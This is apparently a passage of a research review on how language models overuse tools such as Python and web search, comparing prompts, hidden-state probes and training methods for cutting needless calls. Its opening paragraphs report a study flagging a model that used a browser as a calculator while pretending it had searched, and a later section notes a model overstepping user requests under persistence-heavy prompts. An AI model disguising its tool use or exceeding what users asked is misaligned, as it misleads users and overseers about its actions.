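The case is much weaker evidence about needless Python calls, because the tool was a browser and the graders were looking for deception. A reply counted only if the model both used the browser tool as a calculator and behaved as though it had searched. If ChatGPT ran `print(17 + 25)` in Python and openly gave the result, the call would be unnecessary, but the graders would ignore it. If the model used the browser tool to multiply two 12-digit numbers that it couldn't multiply in text, and then claimed to have searched, the graders would flag the reply even though the call was necessary. Nobody reran the flagged conversations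 without the tool, so we can't know how many of the calls were unnecessary.

The rates are also not directly comparable with the results of controlled experiments, such as the 66% of multiplications on which GPT-5.5 used a calculator. The rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is a share of all ChatGPT turns in the sample, most of which presumably involve no arithmetic. If one turn in 100 called for a calculation, 35.2 per 100,000 would be 3.5% of those turns. That figure would still cover only the calculations that the model disguised as searches.

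### Counting needless Python calls in real use

Williams and colleagues track 20 behaviours across 1.3 million conversations, but unnecessary code calls are not among them, so the study does not estimate how often ChatGPT runs Python for sums it could do in text. The closest categories concern honesty about tools. The researchers also replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, but Codex is designed to run code, and the graders again looked for misaligned behaviour.

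With the replay method, a developer could collect real turns in which the model ran a short calculation, replay each one several times without the code tool, and count how often the model still reached the same number. Most real conversations have no answer key, but the original code's output could serve as one once the developer had checked that the code matched the question. The share of turns on which the model nearly always succeeded without the tool would be a direct estimate of the share of unnecessary calls.

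Python should also be easier to replay faithfully than a browser. Web pages change between the original conversation and the replay, while `235 * 48` gives the same output every time. For the Codex sessions, where commands can depend on files and outside services, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code from that time, past tool results and read-only versions of outside services. A self-contained calculation would not need an imitated response, since the developer could run it.

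Outside researchers could make a rough version of the same estimate from public conversations, but those in WildChat are short and mostly don't involve tools. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger forecasting errors for six behaviours connected to tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking, than for the other behaviours. The good match for GPT-5.1 may therefore not extend to other models or to Python.

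### Why instructions are indirect evidence

A developer can also tell a model when to run code, either in the system prompt or in the tool description. Such instructions are much better evidence of what the developer wants than of what the model does, because models don't always comply. For example, Gemma3-27B used the calculator on every multiplication despite its prompt.

An instruction may exist because the model tends to do the opposite. If a system prompt contains an instruction to do small sums in text, the model may rarely run code for them, or it may have done so constantly until somebody added the instruction. Determining which is true would require running the model with and without the instruction.

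The absence of an instruction is just as hard to interpret, because developers can move a rule from the prompt into training. OpenAI did this for a different behaviour, overwriting users' work. It gave earlier models extra prompting against this but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without such heavy prompting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, only slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, so comparing the prompts alone might wrongly suggest that OpenAI had stopped caring about the problem.

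Prompts can still affect tool use in unintended ways. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol could be more prone to go beyond what users had asked for when the system prompt stressed persistence. An instruction to be thorough or to double-check every result could plausibly increase needless calculations in the same way, even if it never mentions Python. Any published rule about when to run code is therefore best read alongside the rest of the prompt, the model version and the date, since the developer may change the prompt or the model at any time.

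## Whether models know they do not need the tool: behaviour, self-reports, instructions and hidden states

A model might run Python for 235 × 48 because it underestimates its chance of multiplying correctly in text. Zeng and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and call a model's misjudgement of what it can do unaided a "knowledge epistemic illusion". Sun and colleagues argue that the model's internal calculations already contain the relevant information before it writes its first token, but that the model fails to act on it. If they are right, a small add-on program could extract the information and prevent many unnecessary calls. If the information is missing, developers would have to train the model to estimate its own abilities better.

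### Inferring misjudgement from calls

Zeng and colleagues base their explanation on the pooled GSM8K and AIME problems, which they grouped by success rate over 1,024 attempts without tools. Tool-call rates were roughly the same across the groups. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even on problems it solved without tools more than 90% of the time.

For each question, they also measured how much the 1,024 answers disagreed, using Shannon entropy:

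H = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of attempts that gave the answer y. If all attempts agree, H is 0. If half give one answer and half another, H is 1. Entropy fell as the success rate rose. This is largely automatic, because a model that is right 95% of the time gives the same answer at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B gained most from the tool on questions where their answers disagreed a lot. A developer could therefore use disagreement to decide when a call is worthwhile, without an answer key. But a model answering a question once has no access to its other 1,023 attempts, so low entropy doesn't show that the model has any indication of how reliable it is.

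The experiment recorded only success rates, answers and calls, so it can't distinguish misjudgement from a habit of calling Python on anything mathematical. The groups also contain different kinds of question, since most of the easy questions are school word problems and many of the hard ones come from AIME. Some groups are tiny, and one for Qwen2.5-32B contained at most five questions.

Another result in the same paper makes habit or prompting a more plausible explanation. In a later table, Qwen3-8B again makes 2.2 calls per GSM8K question and scores 86.1%, while in the main GSM8K comparison it makes about 0.57 calls and scores 94.6%. The test set-ups probably differed. Because the model's abilities were the same in both, the fourfold difference suggests that its call rate depends heavily on something other than an estimate of those abilities.

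### Asking models whether they need help

Wu and colleagues asked models whether they needed help with a question, then compared the replies with the models' tool calls when a tool was available. They used three wordings. One asked for a true-or-false value in a fixed format, one asked whether the model needed help, and one asked whether it knew the answer. None described the specific tool.

How closely tool calls matched reported need varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called tools when it had reported a need. GPT-5.5 rarely reported a need on GSM-Hard, the word problems with large numbers, but sometimes called the calculator anyway. On plain multiplication, it made many calls on problems where it had reported no need.

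GPT-5.5 solves 99% of those multiplications unaided, so its replies about whether it needed the calculator were more accurate than its decisions to call it. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation. However, it also rarely said it needed the calculator on GSM-Hard, where it gets 28% of the questions wrong without it. A model that said "no" for every arithmetic problem would look well informed on the multiplications and overconfident on GSM-Hard. The replies would be evidence of self-knowledge only if they differed between the problems the model solves and the ones it fails.

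The replies also changed noticeably with the wording, so it is hard to treat any one of them as the model's settled estimate. For arithmetic, the wordings also differ in meaning, because a model may not "know" 635 × 270 as it knows a capital city but can still work out the product without help.

In a related web search experiment, GPT-OSS-120B searched on 79 of the 173 questions where searching improved its answer, and on 65 of the 327 where searching didn't help. Its decisions were better than chance, but it missed more than half of the useful searches.

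### Telling models when to call

Sun and colleagues tested five instructions on When2Tool, their benchmark of graded tasks. The instructions required tool use, left the choice to the model, allowed tools "only if necessary", described them as expensive and asked for sparing use, or forbade them. The table shows total tool calls by five of the six models on 2,250 single-step tasks, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

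| Model | Neutral | Only if necessary | Use sparingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2,118 (89.2) | 1,852 (85.7) | 484 (70.7) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 (93.7) | 2,175 (93.5) | 1,020 (77.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 (94.1) | 2,394 (93.5) | 1,912 (93.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 (79.5) | 3,548 (77.7) | 2,868 (81.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 (83.1) | 3,988 (84.4) | 3,431 (84.2) |

Telling models to use the tool "only if necessary" reduced calls by an average of only 0.06 per task. Asking them to use it sparingly reduced calls much more, but also lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 points. The models discriminated to some extent, dropping more calls on easy tasks (0.55 per task) than on hard ones (0.35). But for every 100 calls dropped, they gave about 32 more wrong answers on hard tasks, compared with 11 more on easy ones.

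The models behind these averages differed widely. When told to use tools sparingly, the two smaller Qwen models in the table lost 16 to 19 points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost less than one point, and both Llama models improved slightly. Llama-3.3-70B made 946 fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The same instruction can therefore remove mostly useless calls from one model and mostly useful ones from another, so developers need to test it on the model they plan to use.

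The six models still averaged about 0.6 calls per task when told not to use any tools, compared with about 1.3 with the neutral prompt.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama-3.1-8B made almost no tool calls, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama-3.3-70B made none, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they were going to use a tool, then failed to produce a valid call. Because they failed to carry out their decision, these results reveal little about how well they judge whether they need a tool.

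The Qwen models could follow the instruction. Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct cut its calls by about half and lost 5.8 points. But the extra reasoning takes time, and for a small sum it could easily be longer than the calculation.

Stating a price for each call worked no better. Wu and colleagues gave models a web search tool, a total budget of $10,000 and a price per search, and updated the record of past searches after each question. Models often searched less when the price rose, but most still exceeded the budget even when the prompt stated how many searches remained. None kept its searches under control when the prompt left out the number remaining.

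### Predicting need from hidden states

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses them to predict something about the model or the text. Sun and colleagues built one for each model:

1. They ran the model on 900 training tasks without tools. If it answered a task correctly, they labelled the task 0, for "tool unnecessary". If it failed, they labelled it 1.
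2. They gave the model each task again and recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.
3. They joined the hidden states from all layers into one list. For Qwen3-14B, this list has 209,920 numbers.
4. They trained a logistic regression to predict the labels. It gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability.
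5. They tested the predictions on 2,250 new tasks.

In symbols, the probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of hidden-state values, w the list of weights and b a constant. The result p is the estimated probability that the model would fail without a tool. With far more weights than training tasks, such a probe could simply memorise its examples. The researchers penalised large weights to prevent this, and the new tasks showed that the probe had learned a pattern that carried over.

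The six probes each had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.89 and 0.96, and classified 85% to 89% of the tasks correctly. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task the model fails than to a randomly chosen task it solves, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 90 training tasks, every probe still had an AUROC above 0.81.

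### Prefilling the first sentence

The researchers then used the probe to influence the model's decision, in a method they call Probe&Prefill. If p is below a chosen threshold, the software begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from that sentence but can still act against it. Raising the threshold makes the model answer directly more often. The probe adds less than a millisecond, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

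With a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The table compares it with the neutral prompt.

| Model | Calls | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 → 2,128 | 88.2 → 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2,118 → 1,309 | 89.2 → 88.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 → 1,227 | 93.7 → 92.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 → 1,155 | 94.1 → 90.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 → 2,381 | 79.5 → 69.7 |
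| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 → 2,871 | 83.1 → 88.3 |

The average loss is small partly because Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points. The other five models lost 3.1 points on average, and Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10.

Llama-3.3-70B's improvement probably has little to do with the probe's predictions. Its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the threshold determines which sentence the model receives. Starting the reply with either sentence seems to have helped. For Llama-3.1-8B, the opening sentence itself seems to have reduced accuracy, which was only 69.2% even at the lowest threshold, where the software tells the model to answer directly least often.

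The results for the Qwen models are better evidence that the predictions were useful, but the probe's advantage over asking the model to reason first is modest at similar numbers of calls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 84.8% with the probe (1,026 calls) and 83.4% with reasoning (1,024 calls). Qwen3-14B scored 94.1% with the probe (1,509 calls) and 92.0% with reasoning (1,589 calls). Reasoning looks much worse in the six-model averages because they include the two Llama models that stopped producing valid calls.

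Sun and colleagues also replaced the probe with measures of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's own confidence, while keeping the same opening sentences. In one version, they asked whether the model could solve the task without tools and measured the probability it gave to answering "No". At about 0.76 calls per task, this method reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 was less useful for fine control, because the model gave many tasks the same score. The model's replies still contained some of the same information as the probe.

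On three-step tasks, the method could also add calls that models had wrongly skipped. With a low threshold, Llama-3.3-70B's calls rose from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%.

The researchers also tried the method on web search, using six sets of factual questions and probes trained on part of each set. On one set, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's searches fell by 56%, from 670 to 297, and its accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. Surprisingly, a prompt that made search mandatory also reduced searches on the same questions, to 312, with 36.0% accuracy. Much of the apparent reduction therefore came from the unusually high number of unnecessary searches under the neutral prompt. The set has only 250 questions, so the 3.2-point difference in accuracy between the probe and the mandatory prompt is eight answers.

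### Self-knowledge or signs of a hard question

A probe could score well by detecting features of the question, such as long numbers or unfamiliar names. Suppose a model usually fails when it multiplies three-digit numbers. The probe can learn from the labels that such questions tend to need a tool. The hidden states then have to represent only the kind of question, which any competent model would need to represent anyway. The information about the model's weakness is in the probe's weights.

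Difficulty level alone can't explain the probe's scores. Judging by Qwen3-4B-Instruct's success rates on easy, medium and hard tasks, a classifier given only these labels would have an AUROC of about 0.74, compared with the probe's 0.95. The probe also scored between 0.91 and 0.95 within each level. But each level mixes very different tasks, and the easy ones include both small sums and requests for the MD5 hash of a common word, a 32-character code that a model would have to remember. The probe could therefore score highly even within one level by recognising the type of task.

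Sun and colleagues tested this partly by training a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether the model could solve them. The original probe did better, reaching 88.5% accuracy with 0.58 calls per task, compared with 85.5% and 0.64 for the difficulty probe. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the difficulty probe had a third less training data and saw no medium tasks. They accept that their results don't rule out the possibility that the original probe relies on surface signs of difficulty.

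They also trained probes on three of the five task types in each category and tested them on all five. These probes worked about as well as the originals, but most of the task types in the test were also in the training data. A harder test applied the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to the web search questions without retraining it. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, so the probe generalised partly but was much less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

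The mixture of tasks also affects the score. When2Tool's questions range from the capital of France to invented treaties, so it is relatively easy to separate those that need a tool from those that don't. Wu and colleagues used hidden states to predict whether a model needed the tool on three sets of more similar web search questions, and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.88. For Gemma3-27B, the AUROCs were 0.62, 0.54 and 0.50.

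They also compared their predictor with a classifier that saw only the question's text. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hidden-state predictor led to a factual accuracy score of 0.78 with 351 searches, while the text classifier led to 0.71 with 348. This suggests that the hidden states contain information that a smaller model can't easily get from the text, but that information may still be about the question. For example, a large model may represent how obscure a person or place is without representing whether it knows the answer.

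A better test would use two models that fail on different questions. Researchers could try to predict the first model's failures from each model's hidden states. If both sets predicted them equally well, the probe would be detecting difficult questions. If the first model's own hidden states worked clearly better on questions that only one of the models fails, that would be good evidence of self-knowledge. Neither group reports this test.

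### When needing help doesn't make a call useful

Wu and colleagues' latent need estimator is a small neural network that predicts from the final layer's hidden state whether the model will fail without a tool. The system calls the tool only on questions where the estimator predicts a failure. The table shows the percentage of GSM-Hard questions answered correctly, with the percentage that had a tool call in brackets. "Best possible" means choosing the better outcome for each question with hindsight.

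| Model | No calls | Model's own choice | Estimator | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 | 65 (31) | 67 (27) | 70 (4) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 | 61 (63) | 62 (34) | 70 (8) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60 | 59 (56) | 60 (38) | 66 (6) |
| Gemma3-27B | 59 | 56 (94) | 59 (29) | 67 (8) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 52 | 51 (5) | 43 (43) | 57 (5) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 18 | 2 (97) | 10 (86) | 19 (1) |

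The estimator's clearest success was with Gemma3-27B, where it cut calls from 94% of the questions to 29% and raised the score from 56% to 59%. But Gemma also scores 59% with no calls, so the remaining calls brought no overall benefit. Only GPT-OSS-120B scored higher with the estimator than without a calculator, by one point.

For Mistral3.1-24B, the estimator increased calls from 5% to 43% and lowered the score from 51% to 43%. The estimator was right to predict frequent failures, since Mistral gets 48% of the questions wrong unaided. The score fell because Mistral uses the calculator badly, scoring only 28% when it had to use it. To decide whether to call, the system has to estimate whether the tool will help as well as whether it is needed, and Wu and colleagues found that help was much harder to predict than need.

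The estimator worked much better on plain multiplication, where most models use the calculator reliably. The researchers allowed calls on only 40% of the problems, choosing those with the highest predicted need. Gemma3-27B scored 78%, close to the maximum of 82% for that number of calls. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum, also 82%. When the models themselves chose when to use the calculator, they scored 65% and 66%.

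The comparison favours the estimator because it ranked all the problems before allocating any calls, while the models' own calls counted in order until the limit was reached. Gemma called the calculator on every problem, so its calls counted only for the first 40%, regardless of need. The problems ranged from products of two short numbers to products of seven longer ones, so a rule that counted digits might have picked nearly the same problems as the estimator without using hidden states. The researchers don't report such a rule.

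Without a limit, the estimator sometimes removed too many calls. GPT-OSS-120B's calls on multiplication fell from 61% to 4%, and its score dropped from 100% to 91%. The model scores 90% with no calculator, so the estimator missed most of the problems that needed one.

### Whether both explanations can hold

The two explanations conflict only if "misjudge" means that the model has no information about its chances of success. A model could represent 235 × 48 as a problem it will probably solve and still call Python, because training has made calling it the usual response to multiplication. Someone who saw only the call would conclude that the model had underestimated itself, even though a probe would find the information in its hidden states.

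The evidence better supports a weaker version of Sun and colleagues' explanation, in which hidden states contain information that predicts failure but models often don't use it well when deciding whether to call the tool. It is less clear that this information amounts to self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues show that models decide poorly, but not what estimate, if any, those decisions are based on. They also reduced calls through preference training that favoured solutions with fewer calls, but this could have corrected the models' estimates, helped them make better use of information they already had, or weakened a habit of calling the tool.

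Researchers could separate these possibilities with the questions that Zeng and colleagues ran 1,024 times. They would train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict the measured success rates, then alter those states to raise or lower the predicted rate and see whether the number of tool calls changed. If a lower predicted rate led to more calls, the model's decision would depend on that information, and errors in it could cause unnecessary calls. If the probe predicted success accurately but the number of calls stayed the same, the hidden states would contain the information without the model using it to decide whether to call the tool.

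## Training on examples of when to call

Developers can also train the model on prepared solutions that call a tool for some steps and do the rest in text. Before training, they have to determine which calls are necessary, relying on a person, a stronger model or a measurement. The published methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### A label for every step

Qian and colleagues built the SMART training set from about 5,000 questions that each mix easy and hard parts:

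- 2,671 are competition mathematics problems, and the tool is Python.
- 1,287 combine a settled fact with a recent one, and the tool is web search.
- 997 are vague requests, and the tool puts a question to the user, played by a GPT model.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the solutions:

1. It split each question into steps.
2. It labelled each step as needing a tool or not, using the known answer as a guide.
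3. It wrote out the reasoning for steps without a tool. For the others it wrote a tool request, and software ran the request and added the result.
4. It added a justification to each step, explaining why the tool was or wasn't needed.

People checked 5% of the output at each stage and approved more than 95% of what they saw.

For example, a problem might need the area of a right triangle with short sides of 30 and 40, and then a sum of 500 terms. The prepared solution would work out 30 × 40 ÷ 2 = 600 in text, with a remark that this is simple arithmetic. It would then run Python for the sum, with a remark that so many additions are error-prone.

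The researchers then trained five Llama and Mistral models on the same labels using supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce a given set of example texts. Each model receives the question and the solution so far, and learns to write the next part, up to the next tool call or the final answer.

### What SMART changed

Qian and colleagues report that training reduced tool use by 24% and improved performance by 37% over the best alternative for each model. Both figures are averages over very different tasks. Calls fell by 65% in mathematics and 40% on the search questions, but rose by 33% on the vague requests, where asking the user is usually right. The 37% is the mean of five relative improvements, three of which are for the vague requests. Performance improved by 16% on the search questions and only 7% in mathematics.

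The table shows the results on 400 mathematics test problems. "Before" refers to the original model, which was free to choose whether to use tools and was prompted to use them only when necessary.

| Model | Calls per problem, before → after | Correct without tools (%) | Correct with tools (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.60 | 17.25 | 13.25 → 22.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.88 | 53.00 | 51.00 → 54.75 |
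| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 2.35 → 0.82 | 47.00 | 46.00 → 49.50 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.55 → 0.79 | 72.25 | 76.00 → 69.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.94 | 70.00 | 67.50 → 72.50 |

Four of the five models had scored lower with tools than without them, so most of the calls that training eliminated were probably of little use. Mistral-Small, the exception, lost 6.25 points and ended up below its score without tools, so the training either removed useful calls or made the model worse at mathematics.

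On two unfamiliar tests, GSM8K and MINTQA, the trained models made about one fifth as many calls on average. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's calls per question fell from 2.53 to 0.76, and its accuracy stayed at about 83%. Mistral-7B's calls fell from 3.56 to 0.45, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 59%. MINTQA asks multi-step questions that mix old and new facts. Llama's searches per question fell from 4.03 to 1.06 and Mistral's from 6.46 to 0.99, while accuracy rose by 13 points for Llama and 15 for Mistral.

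Training sometimes reduced the number of calls without much reducing the share of questions with a needless call. Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate fell from 66% to 38% on GSM8K, but only from 35.6% to 35.2% on the competition problems, although the number of calls there more than halved. The rate counts each question only once, however many calls the model makes on it, so training seems mainly to have stopped repeated calls on the same problem there. If the model could still solve 53% of the competition problems directly, it made at least one call on about two thirds of those it could solve this way. Qian and colleagues list `print(30*40/2)`, run to check the calculation, among the errors that remained common after training.

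The models may also have learned a typical number of calls for each kind of question. The researchers cut each solution into training extracts. If every solution yields one extract per call plus one for the ending, the examples contain about 0.8 calls per mathematics problem, 1.0 per search question and 3.4 per vague request. The trained models averaged 0.8, 1.0 and 3.6. A model could reach those averages through a habit such as "search once", without judging whether each step needs a call.

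### Whose abilities the labels describe

GPT-4o's labels may not fit the models trained on them. GPT-4o solved 79.5% of the mathematics test problems without tools, and Mistral-7B solved 17.25%, so Mistral may need Python for a step that GPT-4o can safely do in text. The researchers also chose the training problems because a GPT model had answered them incorrectly. Labels that underestimate the model being trained encourage unnecessary calls, while labels that overestimate it discourage useful ones.

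In *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters. Their method, TATA, starts with a text solution and a Python solution to every training problem. They gave the model each solution as a worked example and measured how many of 100 other problems it then solved. Broadly, they trained the model on whichever of a problem's two solutions helped more. In a comparison run, GPT-4o chose between the two solutions instead.

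Training on GPT-4o's choices produced less accurate models than TATA did. Across six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.7% with GPT-4o's choices and 68.5% with TATA, while Llama-3-8B averaged 56.3% and 61.5%, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B ran code 1.40 times per problem when trained with TATA, compared with 2.63 times when trained only on Python solutions, with about the same accuracy.

The mismatch between models explains only part of this. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 45.0% when trained on its own selection, 44.6% on the selection made for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.1% on the one made for Llama-3-8B, and 40.3% on GPT-4o's. Measurements from a much larger model were nearly as good as its own. The larger drop with GPT-4o's selection seems to come from relying on GPT-4o's judgment instead of measurements.

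However, TATA doesn't measure whether a model needs code to solve a problem. A Python solution may be the better worked example for other problems even if the model can solve the original problem in text.

### Measuring success without the tool

A more direct approach is to run the model on each training question several times without the tool. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by the share of correct attempts. Their training examples gave a direct answer to questions above a chosen threshold and a tool call for those below it. One test used plain arithmetic and a calculator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the percentage of questions on which the model called the tool.

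| Model | No calculator | Free choice | Ten examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 | 90.3 (75.0) | 91.6 (62.6) | 96.7 (45.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0 | 95.7 (83.4) | 91.2 (32.9) | 97.6 (37.9) |

Qwen2.5-7B needed the calculator on 33% of the questions. When it was free to choose, it therefore made unnecessary calls on at least 50% of all questions. After training, that minimum fell to 5% and accuracy rose. This is the best evidence that prepared examples can reduce unnecessary arithmetic calls while keeping the useful ones, although the training and test questions were of the same kind.

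Xu and colleagues also tried labels that need no answer key, based on how often a model's attempts agreed with one another. With these labels, Qwen's accuracy fell to 82.7%, and it made calls on 17.2% of the questions. A likely reason is that a model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement makes some wrong answers look reliable.

The best threshold depends on the price of a call, and changing the threshold means training a new model. To avoid retraining, the researchers trained another version to give a confidence score with each answer. A developer can adjust the threshold for this version at any time, but the model is slower because it has to write an answer and a score before it can call the tool.

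### Preferring the attempt with fewer calls

Supervised fine-tuning uses only examples to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and limits how far the model drifts from the original by comparing it with a frozen copy.

Suppose 25 pupils each buy a $12 ticket, and the question asks for the total. In one attempt the model writes 12 × 25 = 300. In another it runs `print(12*25)`, runs it again as a check, and answers 300. In DPO, the first can be the preferred response and the second the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

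loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

w is the preferred attempt and l the rejected one. π is an attempt's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in π. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred, direct attempt four times as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the bracket becomes 2.77. With a β of 0.05, the value Zeng and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.63.

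Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each question in GSM8K's training set and paired attempts that had few tool calls, such as none or one, with attempts that had many. They call the method knowledge-aware because it is meant to match the model's tool use to what the model can do unaided. But they describe no minimum success rate for preferring a direct answer. A model that solves a question directly once in 200 tries on average has a 99% chance of at least one correct solution in 1,024 direct attempts. Training the model to prefer that lucky attempt would discourage a call it needs. The risk is small on GSM8K, where the stronger models rarely need the tool, and larger on harder questions.

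Training reduced call turns by 82.8% for ReTool-32B and 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test, with the average number of call turns in brackets.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, before → after | ReTool-32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1 (2.2) → 89.6 (1.6) | 87.3 (2.5) → 94.2 (0.5) |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3 (1.9) → 33.3 (1.4) | 50.0 (3.1) → 53.3 (1.2) |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 (1.2) → 33.3 (1.5) | 36.7 (3.1) → 43.3 (2.5) |

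The two headline reductions come from pooled questions, about 96% of them from GSM8K. If the three tests are weighted equally, the reductions shrink to about 52% and 15%. ReTool-32B still made 2.5 calls per problem on AIME 2025, where it probably needed them more.

On GSM8K, the higher scores mostly recover accuracy the models lost when they were given the tool. In the earlier comparison, ReTool-32B scored 94.9% and Qwen3-8B 96.1% without an interpreter, so neither trained model beats its own text-only score.

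The AIME scores are too noisy to show whether accuracy changed. Each test has 30 problems, so Qwen3-8B's ten-point drop on AIME 2024 is a difference of three problems. Zeng and colleagues describe the scores as averages over eight attempts, but all eight AIME figures in the table equal a whole number of problems out of 30. This is very unlikely for such averages, so the figures may come from single attempts.

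### Using entropy to choose the pairs

Preference pairs can also discourage underuse. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) presents Tool-Light, which was designed for this purpose, and applies it mainly to Qwen2.5-7B with Python and web search.

Entropy here measures uncertainty about the next token, and is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Zeng and colleagues instead measured disagreement between final answers. In a preliminary experiment with search questions, attempts with fewer calls tended to have lower entropy than other attempts at the same question.

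Chen and colleagues first use entropy to produce varied attempts. The model writes one complete solution, and software finds the steps whose opening tokens have the highest average entropy. The model then writes several continuations from those points. These continuations share their beginnings, so they take less computation than the same number of complete attempts. The researchers mix them with ordinary attempts.

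Entropy also helps to decide which attempt to prefer. In the first round of DPO, the preferred attempt from the branched set is the correct one with the fewest calls and lowest entropy, and the rejected one is a wrong attempt with more calls. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the researchers sort the questions again by how often it succeeds:

- On easy questions, they prefer a correct attempt with few calls and low entropy to the wrong attempt with the most calls.
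- On hard questions, they prefer the longest correct attempt to the shortest wrong one, so that the model learns to make the calls it needs.

Length is an indirect way to encourage calls, because a long solution may be all text. The rejected attempts are also always wrong, so the model can learn from these pairs that correct reasoning is better without learning that reaching 300 in text is better than reaching it through Python.

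The average score on ten tests was 56.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 58.0% after two of the later rounds. The score on GSM8K rose from 89.4% to 92.0%. Chen and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the score on each question by the number of calls, and Tool-Light beats the methods they compared it with on this measure. But the measure is undefined when a model makes no calls, which is the best outcome for a simple sum.

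A larger limitation is that Tool-Light's preference pairs come only from questions that the original model got wrong without tools. The supervised stage uses a wider set, but the pairs give the model little practice at questions it should answer directly. In an example meant to show the method's efficiency, the trained model must count the integers whose square root is between 2 and 3.5. It lists all eight in text, from 5 to 12, and then runs Python to count them. Tool-Light's single call looks like an improvement because the rival model makes two, but it was unnecessary too.

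Models can call tools unnecessarily even when a message isn't a question. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that an intermediate version of its small Tamil model called a tool on 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none, and searched Wikipedia for "hi". The paper does not attribute this behavior to the fine-tuning examples alone.

### The price of finding out

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that training models to use tools selectively shifts work to preparing data and running code during training. Zeng and colleagues' method is an extreme case. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so 1,024 attempts at each come to 7.7 million. If ReTool-32B made about three calls per attempt, preparing its training pairs took some 24 million calls. Training saved 2.56 calls per question, so the model would have to answer about nine million similar questions to save more calls than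 the preparation used. A popular product could pass that number quickly, but a small company's internal tool might never reach it.

Far fewer attempts would probably be enough. A pair needs only one good attempt and one wasteful one, and with 64 attempts, a success rate of one half has a standard error of 0.06. Using 64 attempts would reduce the computation needed for preparation to a sixteenth. TATA requires about 200 short test answers per training problem, 100 for each kind of solution.

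SMART takes much less work per model because it doesn't measure what each model can do. GPT-4o labels the questions once, and any number of models can learn from those labels.

### When the model outgrows its labels

Suppose a model multiplies three-digit numbers correctly 30% of the time, so its training examples call Python for them. If a later version gets 98% right, the same examples encourage unnecessary calls. Labels can also come to overstate what a model can do without code, since reinforcement learning with code made Bai and colleagues' model worse at answering in text. The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in Sun and colleagues' no-tool tests suggests that such changes in ability can be large.

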